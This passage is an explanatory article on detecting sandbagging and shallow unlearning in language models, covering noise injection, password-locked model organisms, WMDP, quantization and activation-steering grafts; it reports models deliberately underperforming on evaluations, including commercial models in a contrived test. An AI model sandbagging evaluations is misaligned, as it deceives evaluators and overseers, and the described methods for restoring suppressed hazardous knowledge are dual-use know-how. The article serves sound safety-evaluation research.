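# How tests for hidden or unlearned AI capabilities can also restore them

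## What is the difference between a hidden capability and a removed one?

AI developers, government institutes and outside auditors run capability evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks used to score what a large language model can do. Some cover dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and many developers' safety plans tie the strength of their safeguards to the results. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, but a low one could mean that the model never learned the subject, that it knows the subject and gives wrong answers anyway, or that its developer trained it to stop answering without removing the knowledge.

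Evaluators try to tell a hidden capability from a removed one by bringing it back. They add random noise to the model, alter its internal state while it runs, or train it a little more, and then test it again. Researchers call this elicitation, a term for any procedure that aims to make a model show its full ability. If the model now does well on a test it failed before, the ability was probably there all along. But someone who wants a dangerous ability can run the same procedure and end up with a model that has lost its safeguard.

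### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they store whatever the model has learned. They do not change in ordinary use. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes for each prompt as it works through the layers of its network. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. It changes the weights, though often not by much.

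Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving the underlying ability almost untouched. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this on harmless toy problems, such as counting how often a given symbol occurs in a string, where they knew exactly which ability each model started with. When they fine-tuned the models to count a different symbol, the original skill seemed to disappear but had mostly survived. Training had added a small transformation, which they call a "wrapper", on top of an intact mechanism. Deleting a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour, as did brief training on the original kind of data. The models were small, and the most realistic check used simple children's stories, so the result may not hold for commercial systems.

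A suppressed capability is one the model does not show but its weights still support. If a capability has been removed, the model can regain it only by learning it again, which would take about as much training as learning it for the first time.

### Who intends the low score

"Sandbagging" is a sporting term for playing below one's real level to gain an advantage later. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues defined it for AI as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) credits them with the first formal definition and explains both terms. "Strategic" means that the developer or the AI system itself deliberately initiated the underperformance, and "underperformance" means that the ability shown is meaningfully below the real one. Van der Weij and colleagues also showed that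 prompting or fine-tuning could make the language models of the time do badly on chosen capability evaluations while their general performance held up. An evaluator who sees normal results everywhere else has no obvious reason to suspect sandbagging.

A developer might want a low score to avoid restrictions on releasing the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this with Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. A model can also lower its own score. Tice and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which several commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, underperformed without being told to after coming across a note that too good a result would keep them from deployment. However, the researchers had built the scenario to provoke this behavior.

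In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests so that users get nothing from it on those topics. The refusals are visible in the transcript, but the knowledge remains in the model, and people regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusal.

Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that even a jailbroken model cannot supply knowledge it lacks. This protection depends on the knowledge being gone. If unlearning merely suppresses it, the model still has the knowledge, just as a model trained to refuse does.

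Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability through shallow unlearning can produce a sandbagging model by mistake. They raise the same worry about training a model not to refuse. If the training addresses only explicit refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead of openly refusing. Under the strict definition from Tice and colleagues, these cases are borderline because the developer meant to make the model safer and did not plan to mislead anyone. An outside auditor is in much the same position whether or not the developer meant to mislead, because the model scores low even though its weights support the ability. In these borderline cases, the developer may also sincerely report that the ability is gone.

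### What would count as removal

Researchers have proposed several standards for real removal, and a model can meet one while failing another.

The strictest applies to single facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948, as their example. Imagine a world in which the answer was 1949, and a model trained in that world. If unlearning has removed the date, the weights afterwards should not differ between the two worlds, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Write Y for the correct answer, θ for the weights after the original training, and U for the unlearning process. Removal is complete if and only if

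I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, somebody with the unlearned weights and unlimited ingenuity could do no better than guess. Deeb and Roger restrict this definition to facts that are practically impossible to work out from general knowledge.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning in terms of the training data instead. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this, and they classify much of the safety work that uses the name as suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal. Under their definition, a lower score is not always better. A model that never saw the forgotten data would still get some related questions partly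 right from its other knowledge, so a model that fails all of them does not resemble one that never learned.

That standard suits a request to delete someone's data better than it suits the removal of a dangerous ability, because it allows the unlearned model to keep any skill that the retrained model would also have. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild hazardous knowledge by combining harmless pieces it retained. An unlearned model could therefore match the retrained one exactly and still be dangerous.

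The effort needed to restore an ability is closer to what a safety evaluator needs to know, and it allows for degrees. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), separates behavioural suppression, where the model stops answering under standard prompts but the knowledge may persist, from a deeper weakening of the model's internal representations, where partial recovery may still be possible. It puts most methods based on gradients, the signals that steer training, in the behavioural group. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), explains that developers settle for suppression because true removal often means modifying all the weights, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the rest of the model. Deeb and Roger identify a problem with using effort as a measure. Without a reliable baseline, nobody can say whether the number of training steps needed to restore knowledge is small enough to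 mean it was "hidden".

### Models with a known secret

Evaluators never learn whether an ordinary model has a hidden ability, so they have no way to check whether a test for hidden abilities works on it. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a behaviour, so that they can compare a test's result with the truth. The name comes from biology, where laboratories study fruit flies and mice in place of humans.

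The usual model organism for studying hidden capabilities is the password-locked model of Greenblatt and colleagues. They fine-tune a capable model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. In the coding version, a model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate the poor programs of a model with one billion unless the password appeared, so an evaluator without the password sees only poor programs.

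If performance jumps when the password appears, the model was underperforming and had not lost the skill, provided that the string itself doesn't help with the task. Researchers can then try an elicitation method without access to the password and measure how much of the known ability it recovers. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model whose sandbagging grew out of its own goals or reasoning, so these tests may somewhat overstate how well a method would work on such a model.

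Testing for hazardous knowledge requires a different kind of stand-in, because a public test made of dangerous questions would be dangerous too. The usual choice is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 assembling its four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge, and the team filtered out sensitive and export-controlled information. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions; an earlier count was 4,157. Evaluators use WMDP to measure what a model knows and to check whether unlearning has worked.

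The WMDP benchmark is still in use, and current open-weight models score well above the 25% expected from guessing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, reports that Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on the 1,273 biology questions and 76.5% on the 408 chemistry questions, while the model being assessed scored 78.1% and 64.6%.

Li and colleagues note that a model with a high WMDP score may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise treats the chemistry score as a measure of forced-choice knowledge, not operational ability. Li and colleagues also write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That inference is reasonable if nobody has tried to lower the model's score, but it is less secure if someone has, and WMDP is also meant to grade such models.

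A score of 25%, the level expected from chance, is also weaker evidence of removal than it seems. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models scored about 50% on the biology questions when they saw only the answer options, and it offers a cleaner subset of 868 questions. Some of the shortcuts behind that score presumably require no biology. If so, an unlearned model that scores exactly 25% has lost the ability to guess well along with the biology, which looks more like suppression than removal. A score far below chance would be clearer evidence of suppression, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer must have access to it, which a score at chance can't show. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this reasoning from clinical tests of whether a patient's symptoms are genuine.

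### Levels of access

The elicitation methods a person can use depend on the access the developer gives them. With prompt access, they can only write inputs and read outputs. A fine-tuning service also lets them submit training examples and use the modified model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. With the full weights, they can also read and alter activations, add noise, and retrain the model however they like. Releasing the weights openly gives this full access to anyone who can download and run the model.

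Researchers call prompts-only access "black-box", full access "white-box", and the range between them "grey-box", but the boundaries vary between papers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists fine-tuning under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box. Tice and colleagues use "grey-box" for permission to modify the weights without seeing their values. Stating what the tester can do is therefore safer than relying on these labels.

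Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access to a model reduces false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that tests miss. They also report that outside evaluators are often limited to prompts. As a result, anyone with an open-weight model can test it more thoroughly than an official auditor may be allowed to test a closed one.

### What elicitation can and cannot prove

A successful elicitation proves that the ability was present only if the procedure did not supply the ability itself. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate this with translation from French. A prompt can fairly ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it cannot include a French dictionary, because the answers would then be in the prompt.

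Fine-tuning is the difficult case because it can either reveal an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or a change to the activations can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. That definition of latent seems too strict, because in Jain and colleagues' toy models, very little training revived a mechanism that was demonstrably still there. Deeb and Roger have a neater solution. They train the unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then test it on others that can't be inferred from the first group. Learning the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one, so any accuracy regained on the second group must come from knowledge still in the weights. For facts from the original training, they recovered at least 88% of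 the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

Failing to elicit a capability proves much less than succeeding. No one can try every prompt, and a future method may succeed where today's fail. In a preprint of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that neither adversarial attacks nor linear probes, simple classifiers that look for information in a model's activations, could recover what their unlearning method had targeted. Deeb and Roger recount that RMU, the method in the published version, withstood many automated attacks before people broke it with handwritten prompts. Probes on RMU models still found little, even though jailbreaks worked on the same models.

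When a method fails to recover an ability, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is stronger if the same method often succeeds on models known to hide an ability, and researchers build password-locked models mainly to measure this. Even a method that usually succeeds on those models could still miss an ability that another model hides in a different way.

A developer who claims that knowledge is gone can offer only a list of failed attacks as evidence. A critic needs just one successful attack to refute the claim, and the most convincing result is a model that answers the questions again. Such a model is harmless if the restored knowledge is coding or school mathematics, but if the knowledge is hazardous and the model is open-weight, the critic's evidence is also a working copy of the model without its safeguard.

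## How does random noise in the weights expose sandbagging?

Noise injection is a crude way to bring back a hidden ability. The tester changes every weight by a small random amount and repeats the test, without needing a password, examples to train on, or any knowledge of how the model hides the ability. The noise usually makes a model perform worse, but Tice and colleagues found that a sandbagging model sometimes performs better, and they used this difference to detect sandbagging.

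### The procedure

The tester starts by scoring the untouched model on a benchmark. This score is the baseline, b. They then draw one random number for every weight from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, multiply all the numbers by a noise level σ, and add them to the weights. If θ stands for the original weights and ε for the random numbers, the noised model has the weights

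θ′ = θ + σε.

At a tiny σ the model behaves as before, and at a large one it produces nonsense. Nobody knows in advance which levels in between will be informative, so the tester raises σ in steps and scores the model at each one. A single set of random numbers may happen to miss whatever holds the score down. The tester therefore repeats the sweep with several sets, each generated from a different starting number called a seed. If m is the best score that any noised version reached, the improvement ratio is

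φ = m / b.

A ratio above 1 means that at least one noised version beat the original.

Tice and colleagues treat improvement under noise as a sign of sandbagging because they assume that noise rarely makes a model much better if it is already showing its true ability. They also assume that noise sometimes disrupts whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform, while leaving enough of the ability intact to raise the score.

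Noise may disrupt the underperformance before the ability because the underperformance is more fragile. A model learns its skills over a very long training run, whereas the sandbagging in these experiments is added later, by a few sentences in a prompt or a short bout of fine-tuning. The toy models of Jain and colleagues, in which deleting a few weights often restored an old skill, also fit this explanation. But it is still a hypothesis, inferred from the fact that scores rose under noise.

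### Results in three settings

Tice and colleagues tested the method on models they knew were underperforming. In the simplest setting, they prompted the model to do badly. Noise raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, and a classifier based on the models' responses to noise separated sandbagging from honest behaviour with 96.2% accuracy.

That accuracy would be less impressive in an audit where sandbagging is rare. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models, ten of which are sandbagging, and the classifier is wrong equally often about sandbagging and honest models. It would catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 38 honest models.

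Password-locked models are harder to unlock with noise because their underperformance is in the weights and doesn't depend on an instruction that the model might stop following. Roger (2025) reports in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* that noise unlocked these models only partially.

The third setting is closest to what evaluators worry about. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, had an incentive to score badly but no instruction to do so. It solved 20 of 30 maths problems (66.6%) without noise and all 30 with noise, an improvement ratio of 30/20 = 1.5. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because a model with a two-in-three chance on each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts, far more attempts than anyone would make in a noise sweep. However, the result comes from one model and a short set of problems that it could evidently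 solve, so it does not show how noise would affect scores on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project from the ARENA training programme in AI safety, is a small independent replication. It used a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 350 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The author prompted the model to underperform, then tested five noise levels with each of ten seeds. Accuracy recovered for some seeds but not for others. In some cases a little noise lowered the score, and scaling up what was meant to be the same noise pattern then raised it, although the author was not entirely sure that the code kept the pattern fixed.

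In the replication, the model mostly sandbagged by skipping its working and guessing, and its accuracy across the runs closely followed how often it did this. So in most of the successful runs, the noise seems to have got the model working through the problems again. Whether the model sandbagged at all also depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompt, which suggests that almost any change could easily disrupt this kind of underperformance.

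### Reading the ratio

The improvement ratio φ means little without the two scores used to calculate it. It can become very large when the baseline is close to zero. A model that goes from 1 right answer in 100 to 30 has φ = 30, but if it had started with 2 right answers, φ would be 15. With no right answers at the start, φ is undefined. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, φ cannot exceed 1/b, where b is the baseline accuracy. Mistral Large started at 66.6%, so its highest possible ratio was 1.5, and a ratio of 30 for another model would not be twenty times stronger evidence of sandbagging.

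Taylor and colleagues compared the effects of different prompts using both the plain difference in scores and an odds ratio, which makes gains from different baselines easier to compare. An odds ratio would help here too, although it also fails when a score is 0 or 100%.

A further complication is that noise can raise a model's score on multiple-choice tests without recovering any ability. If a model deliberately avoids the right answers and scores 5% on four-option questions, enough noise to make it choose at random would raise its score to about 25%, a ratio of 5. The original score would already be good evidence of sandbagging because it is so far below chance, but the noised model would be useless.

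An honest model can also get a ratio slightly above 1 without improving, because m is the best of many results. Say its true score is 70%, and mild noise leaves the average there but gives individual runs a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 50 independent runs will then be about 4.5 points above 70% on average, giving φ = 74.5/70, or roughly 1.06. More seeds and noise levels raise the ratio further, so a thorough sweep makes honest models look slightly more suspicious.

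A perturbed version of a model can beat the original by luck, so the winners need a second test on new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) does this with ordinary models. It draws 300 random perturbations, keeps the 20 that score best on one set of questions, and tests those on a separate set. On GSM8K, at least some of the selected versions still beat the original in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only 20% did, which suggests that most had won the first round by luck.

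### Honest models that improve

Rescoring deals with luck, but it can't help if noise really does improve honest models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, report that it often does. They define a quantity called solution density as the probability that a random perturbation raises a model's score s by at least some margin:

δ(margin) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + margin ],

where ε is Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this probability rose steadily with size. Small models sat near a local peak, where almost any change made them worse. The larger ones had many better versions close by.

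This casts doubt on the assumption that noise hardly ever helps an honest model, especially for the large models that evaluators care about most. One of Gan and Isola's toy experiments suggests a reason. They trained a small network to continue several kinds of curve, then asked it to continue a straight line. Some noised copies did this much better than the original, apparently because the noise had shifted a general-purpose network towards the behaviour the test required. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, and noise couldn't improve it. The assumption may therefore hold for a model that is already at its best on a task, but a general-purpose model often isn't, even when nobody has tried to hold it back.

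Gan and Isola caution that some of their gains come from better formatting of answers and only some from better reasoning. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) dispute that the nearby weights are needed. They leave the model unchanged and add a random bias to its logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next piece of text. On most reasoning tasks this works at least as well as adding noise to all the weights, provided that the tester again tries many versions, selects the best and lets them vote. They attribute the gains to variety, selection and voting. This dispute matters less for a sandbagging test, because on either account noise can raise the score of a model that isn't hiding anything.

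Comparing score changes across tasks may help testers tell whether noise has disabled sandbagging. Gan and Isola's improved versions each gained on one task and often got worse at others. Noise that disabled a general tendency to underperform should instead raise scores on every affected task at once. Checking for that pattern would miss a model that sandbags on only one subject.

### Noise after the auditing game

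Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested noise against better-hidden sandbagging. They had run an auditing game in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to find them. After the game, they added noise to the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, both built from Llama 3.3 70B. They called the technique "fuzzing", after the software-testing practice of feeding a program random inputs. They added the noise through small adapter matrices rather than to every weight directly. In a check on models prompted to sandbag, this version still worked, with typical improvement ratios of about 2.

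The effect was much weaker on the trained models. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the spread within each group (0.116 and 0.076) is larger than the gap between the averages, so no threshold would separate the two groups cleanly.

The ratio itself partly explains this. Cedar scored 75% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 90% when given its password, so even a complete recovery would have meant a ratio of only 1.2. (Its best ratio there was about 1.25, but the excess could be due to luck.) On a set of hacking exercises, however, the password raised its score from 31% to 58%, a ratio of almost 1.9, so there was much more room for improvement than the average result with noise would suggest.

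Noise also raised the scores of the unlocked versions of the same models, and it raised Oak's scores on tasks where the team had not intended any sandbagging. To find out why, Taylor and colleagues compared each model's improvement ratio with how far its score had fallen below the original Llama model's. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.74), and the trend was similar with and without the password. Oak had apparently lost some performance as a side effect of its training, and noise restored some of it.

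This fits well with Gan and Isola's results. The effect of noise seems to depend on the gap between what a model does and what it could do, whatever caused that gap. A high ratio is a good reason to think that a capability score is too low, which is useful to know when the capability is dangerous. But it is weak evidence that a developer or a model is deliberately hiding something. The researchers were also able to compare against the original Llama model only because they had it, and an outside auditor usually wouldn't.

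### Longer answers and harder tasks

Most of the encouraging results come from tasks with short answers. A noised model only has to get one letter right to answer a multiple-choice question, but in a long solution it has to stay coherent and avoid sandbagging at every step, with the noise still in its weights.

Roger tested this with noise in the activations instead of the weights. He told a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes. Noise helped a great deal when the model had to answer immediately, but only moderately when it could reason step by step, partly because it then tended to ignore the instruction and work through the problems correctly.

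Roger then tested a password-locked model from Greenblatt and colleagues that had learned to give poor solutions to competition maths problems. On 32 problems, noise produced no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next word, the usual setting for evaluating it. When the choice of words was more random, the best of 100 noise patterns gave a small gain. He also tried to build on the rare successes by generating many solutions under noise and training the model on the correct ones, but the noise never really helped. He calls the overall results "lukewarm" and the outlook for long, complex behaviours especially poor, though he notes that researchers have explored only a small fraction of the ways to add noise.

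Noise can fail even when the answers are short. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared noise with a form of activation steering on eleven password-locked models, mostly using multiple-choice questions. They report that noise failed on all eleven while steering succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the partial unlocking in Tice and colleagues' experiments. The locks may have differed in strength, and the result of such a comparison also depends on how many random seeds and noise levels the researchers tried.

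The results are slightly more hopeful for tasks in which a model acts over many steps. Taylor and colleagues were surprised that they could still detect an effect in tic-tac-toe and in the hacking exercises, although it was noisier than on plain questions. However, testing ten seeds at five noise levels requires 50 complete runs of the evaluation, which is manageable for multiple choice but a problem when every attempt at a task takes a long time.

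A flat result under noise is therefore poor evidence that a model is honest. Roger's locked model could do the maths, but noise under the standard settings did not reveal this ability.

### The warning comes with a better model

Noise injection detects sandbagging by finding an altered version of the model that scores higher, so a successful test always leaves the evaluator with that version. If the original model was withholding a dangerous ability, the altered version withholds less of it. Many other detection methods would tell the evaluator whether the model is sandbagging without changing the model.

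Gan and Isola note that the seed and noise level fully determine a noised model, since a computer can regenerate all the random numbers from the seed. If an evaluator published those two values to make a result reproducible, anyone with the same open weights and software could rebuild the unlocked model.

Gan and Isola use almost the same loop as a training method. Their procedure, RandOpt, generates many noised copies of a model (5,000 in one experiment), scores them on a small set of problems, keeps the best and takes a majority vote among their answers. With the same amount of computation for training, it mostly matched or beat standard methods on models of up to eight billion parameters, without the gradient calculations of ordinary training. For some tasks, a single well-chosen copy already performed decently. The models were not sandbagging, so the results show how well random search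 can improve a model in general, not how well it would undo a safeguard. More direct evidence comes from *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), which found that adding noise to a model's activations can weaken its refusal training.

The risk depends heavily on who has access to the weights. Tice and colleagues' method doesn't require the auditor to see them, so a developer could add the noise on its own servers and send the auditor only the scores. The auditor would learn of possible sandbagging without getting the better-performing version. With open weights, anyone who can run the test can keep that version.

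Noise is currently a fairly poor tool for misuse. The person using it needs a set of questions with known answers to tell which noised version is better. An evaluator can learn a lot from a higher multiple-choice score, but someone trying to cause harm would usually need long, accurate instructions, and noise has worked least well for those. They could also fine-tune the same open weights, which changes a model's behavior more dependably.

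### Knowledge that a developer tried to unlearn

All of these experiments concern abilities that a model withholds or fails to show. There appears to be no published test of whether random noise can restore knowledge that a developer has tried to make a model unlearn.

The closest evidence comes from quantization, storing a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested it on models that had unlearned the contents of certain books. With one unlearning method, the model retained only 13% of its original knowledge at full precision but about 89% after quantization, so the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

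It is tempting to treat rounding as a kind of noise and expect the same from random numbers. But rounding can undo unlearning in a way that random noise cannot. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that quantization with N bits divides the range of the weights into steps of width

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

and moves each weight to the nearest step. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1 and N is 4, so that Δ = 0.125. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.26 to 0.28, rounding sends both values to 0.25 and the change disappears. Unlearning methods often make small changes like this so as not to damage the rest of the model. When a change is smaller than half a step, the old and new values will more often than not round to the same number. If this happens across enough of the weights, the quantized model is practically the original model again.

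Random noise doesn't pull the weights back in this way. Adding the same random number to 0.26 and 0.28 leaves them 0.02 apart. In a model with billions of weights, a random change is also very unlikely to bring the weights noticeably closer to their values before unlearning. Noise could restore the knowledge only by disrupting whatever now keeps the model from using it, as it presumably does in a model prompted to sandbag.

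Adding noise to the weights might restore an unlearned ability if unlearning only lightly suppressed it and left it intact. The poor results on password-locked models give some reason to doubt this, because fine-tuning put those locks in the weights, as unlearning does with its changes. The experiment would be easy to run on harmless facts, but a failure would be weak evidence that the ability was gone, because noise has often failed on models that certainly still had the ability.

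## How does activation steering bring back withheld answers?

Random noise disturbs the whole model, and it worked poorly when the underperformance was trained into the weights. Activation steering is more selective. The tester leaves the weights unchanged and, while the model processes a prompt, shifts its activations along a direction that separates its honest answers from its deliberately bad ones. Early results were discouraging, but several papers from 2026 report much better ones, mostly on multiple-choice questions and on models whose honest behaviour the researchers could switch on at will.

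### Finding the direction

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (the contribution of layer ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters and 28 layers, the list has 3,584 numbers. It can be treated as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, so that moving in one direction means changing many of the numbers together in fixed proportions.

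To find a direction linked to sandbagging, the tester runs the same questions under two conditions. In the honest condition the model answers as well as it can, for example because the prompt contains its password. In the locked condition it underperforms. The tester records the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer, and compares the two averages:

v = (h̄_honest − h̄_locked) / ‖h̄_honest − h̄_locked‖.

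The bars mark averages over the questions, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. Averaging removes much of what is particular to any one question, so v mostly reflects the difference between the two conditions. Part of that difference may have nothing to do with sandbagging. For example, if only one condition's prompts include a password, v may partly reflect the added text.

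### Why the first attempts failed

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of v to the residual stream. According to Le and colleagues, this is the kind that failed in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), where Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with a known hidden ability. They found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring the ability back but steering could not. On programming tasks only fine-tuning worked, and they recommended it over the alternatives.

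Le and colleagues argue that the problem was the way the earlier work used the direction. Their own method, the reference graft, sets the state's position along v to a fixed value taken from honest runs:

h ↦ h + (t* − h·v) v, with t* = h̄_honest · v.

Here h·v is the state's current position along the direction v, and t* is the average position in the honest condition. The graft changes the state's position along v to t* and leaves its components at right angles to v unchanged.

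In one locked model with 1.5 billion parameters, the locked states were at about −28 along this direction and the honest states at about +68. Le and colleagues gradually moved the model's states from the first value to the second and tested its accuracy along the way. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way across (roughly +31), and then levelled off. Steering that stopped short of this threshold therefore had very little effect.

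This explains why another common technique, setting the position to zero, is unreliable. In this model, zero is only 29% of the way from the locked value to the honest value. In a locked model with 32 billion parameters, zeroing recovered 6% of the hidden performance, while the graft recovered 94%. Zeroing did about as well as the graft in a few other models, where the honest value was near zero.

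It is less clear that the threshold explains the failures in *The Elicitation Game*. Adding a large enough multiple of v could also cross the threshold. With the numbers above, a push of 96 would take a typical locked state to the honest value, though the tester would have to find that strength by trial, and the push would move every state by the same distance. Le and colleagues' main comparison covers zeroing, noise and random directions, but not a well-tuned addition. Their explanation is plausible and would be easy to test directly.

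Le and colleagues' graft worked consistently on the eleven password-locked models that noise had failed to unlock, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. (Above 100%, the model did slightly better than it had with its password.) The researchers used about 40 pairs of honest and locked runs to find the direction, but far fewer were enough in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where two pairs gave 97% recovery and five gave 100%.

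The graft is unlikely to have supplied the answers, because it writes the same value into the residual stream for every question and so carries no information about which option is correct. A graft along a random direction recovered almost nothing. The science knowledge must therefore have been in the locked model.

### Writing the signal and reading it

The same three researchers, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), then asked why a graft works at some depths in the network and fails at others. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, they propose that sandbagging happens in two stages. Early layers detect the condition for underperforming, such as a missing password, and write a signal onto the direction v. A later layer uses that signal and the rest of the residual stream to determine the answer.

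Tan and colleagues compare the signal to a sticky note in the margin of an exam paper, with the answer written on the page itself. The model answers honestly if the signal is erased after the last layer has written it and before any layer has acted on it. Erasing it earlier doesn't work because later layers write it again. Erasing it after the model has chosen its answer doesn't work either, because the answer is already in a part of the residual stream that the graft doesn't change.

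They tested this account on three models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B), which they made to sandbag in four ways. First, they instructed the models to answer wrongly. Second, they used fine-tuning to add a password lock. Third, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to train the models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Fourth, they applied circuit breaking on top of a password lock.

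To score the graft they used recovery, the share of the hidden performance that comes back:

R = (acc_graft − acc_locked) / (acc_honest − acc_locked).

R is the fraction of the accuracy gap that the graft closed, with 0 meaning no change and 1 meaning the whole gap. Qwen2.5-7B scored 96% on ARC-Easy when told to answer well and 2% when told to sandbag. The graft gave R = 0.90, or about 87% accuracy. The improvement ratio φ used in noise tests would be about 43 for the same result, mainly because the starting score was low.

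R avoids that distortion, but it requires the model's honest accuracy, which an evaluator knows only for a model organism. It also becomes unstable when the gap is very small. One of the circuit-broken models had a gap of only five percentage points on a second set of questions, so a fall of about 12 points produced R = −2.4.

Tan and colleagues counted a run as successful if grafting at a single layer gave an R of at least 0.7 on questions they had not used to build the graft. The table shows how many runs succeeded. They trained every kind of lock five times per model with different random seeds, except for the prompted version, which involves no training.

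| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 1 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The graft succeeded in 28 of the 33 runs on models that were not circuit-broken, and median recovery across all 33 was 96%. When Tan and colleagues reused the grafts on OpenBookQA, a different set of science questions, 25 of the 33 runs succeeded and median recovery fell to 82%. So the direction is not specific to one set of questions, although the graft was less effective on the second.

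Ten of the fifteen models trained by reinforcement learning gave the same letter for every question when given a sign of an evaluation. Most of them scored about 26%, which is what a model with no knowledge of science would score. That score doesn't indicate a hidden ability, but the graft succeeded on nine of the ten.

The two-stage account predicts some of the failures. One Qwen model was still writing the signal when its first answers began to form, so no single layer lay between the two stages. Grafting at one layer gave R = 0.44, and grafting at many layers together gave 0.95. In one Mistral model, writing the signal and forming the answer were spread over the same long run of layers, and even grafting at all of them reached only 0.16. Four other Mistral models were trained the same way with different random seeds, and the graft succeeded on three of them. An auditor therefore couldn't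 tell from the training method alone whether a graft would work.

Across the 33 runs, the depth where the signal was written most strongly was closely correlated with the depth where the graft worked best (r = 0.84). This supports the proposed order of events. It doesn't show that the model sandbags only through v, and a later experiment by the same researchers gives some reason to doubt that it does.

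### Why circuit-broken models resist

On the fifteen circuit-broken models, median recovery was about 2%, and no run succeeded at any layer. Circuit breaking retrains a model so that its internal states on chosen inputs, in this case prompts without the password, move away from their original values.

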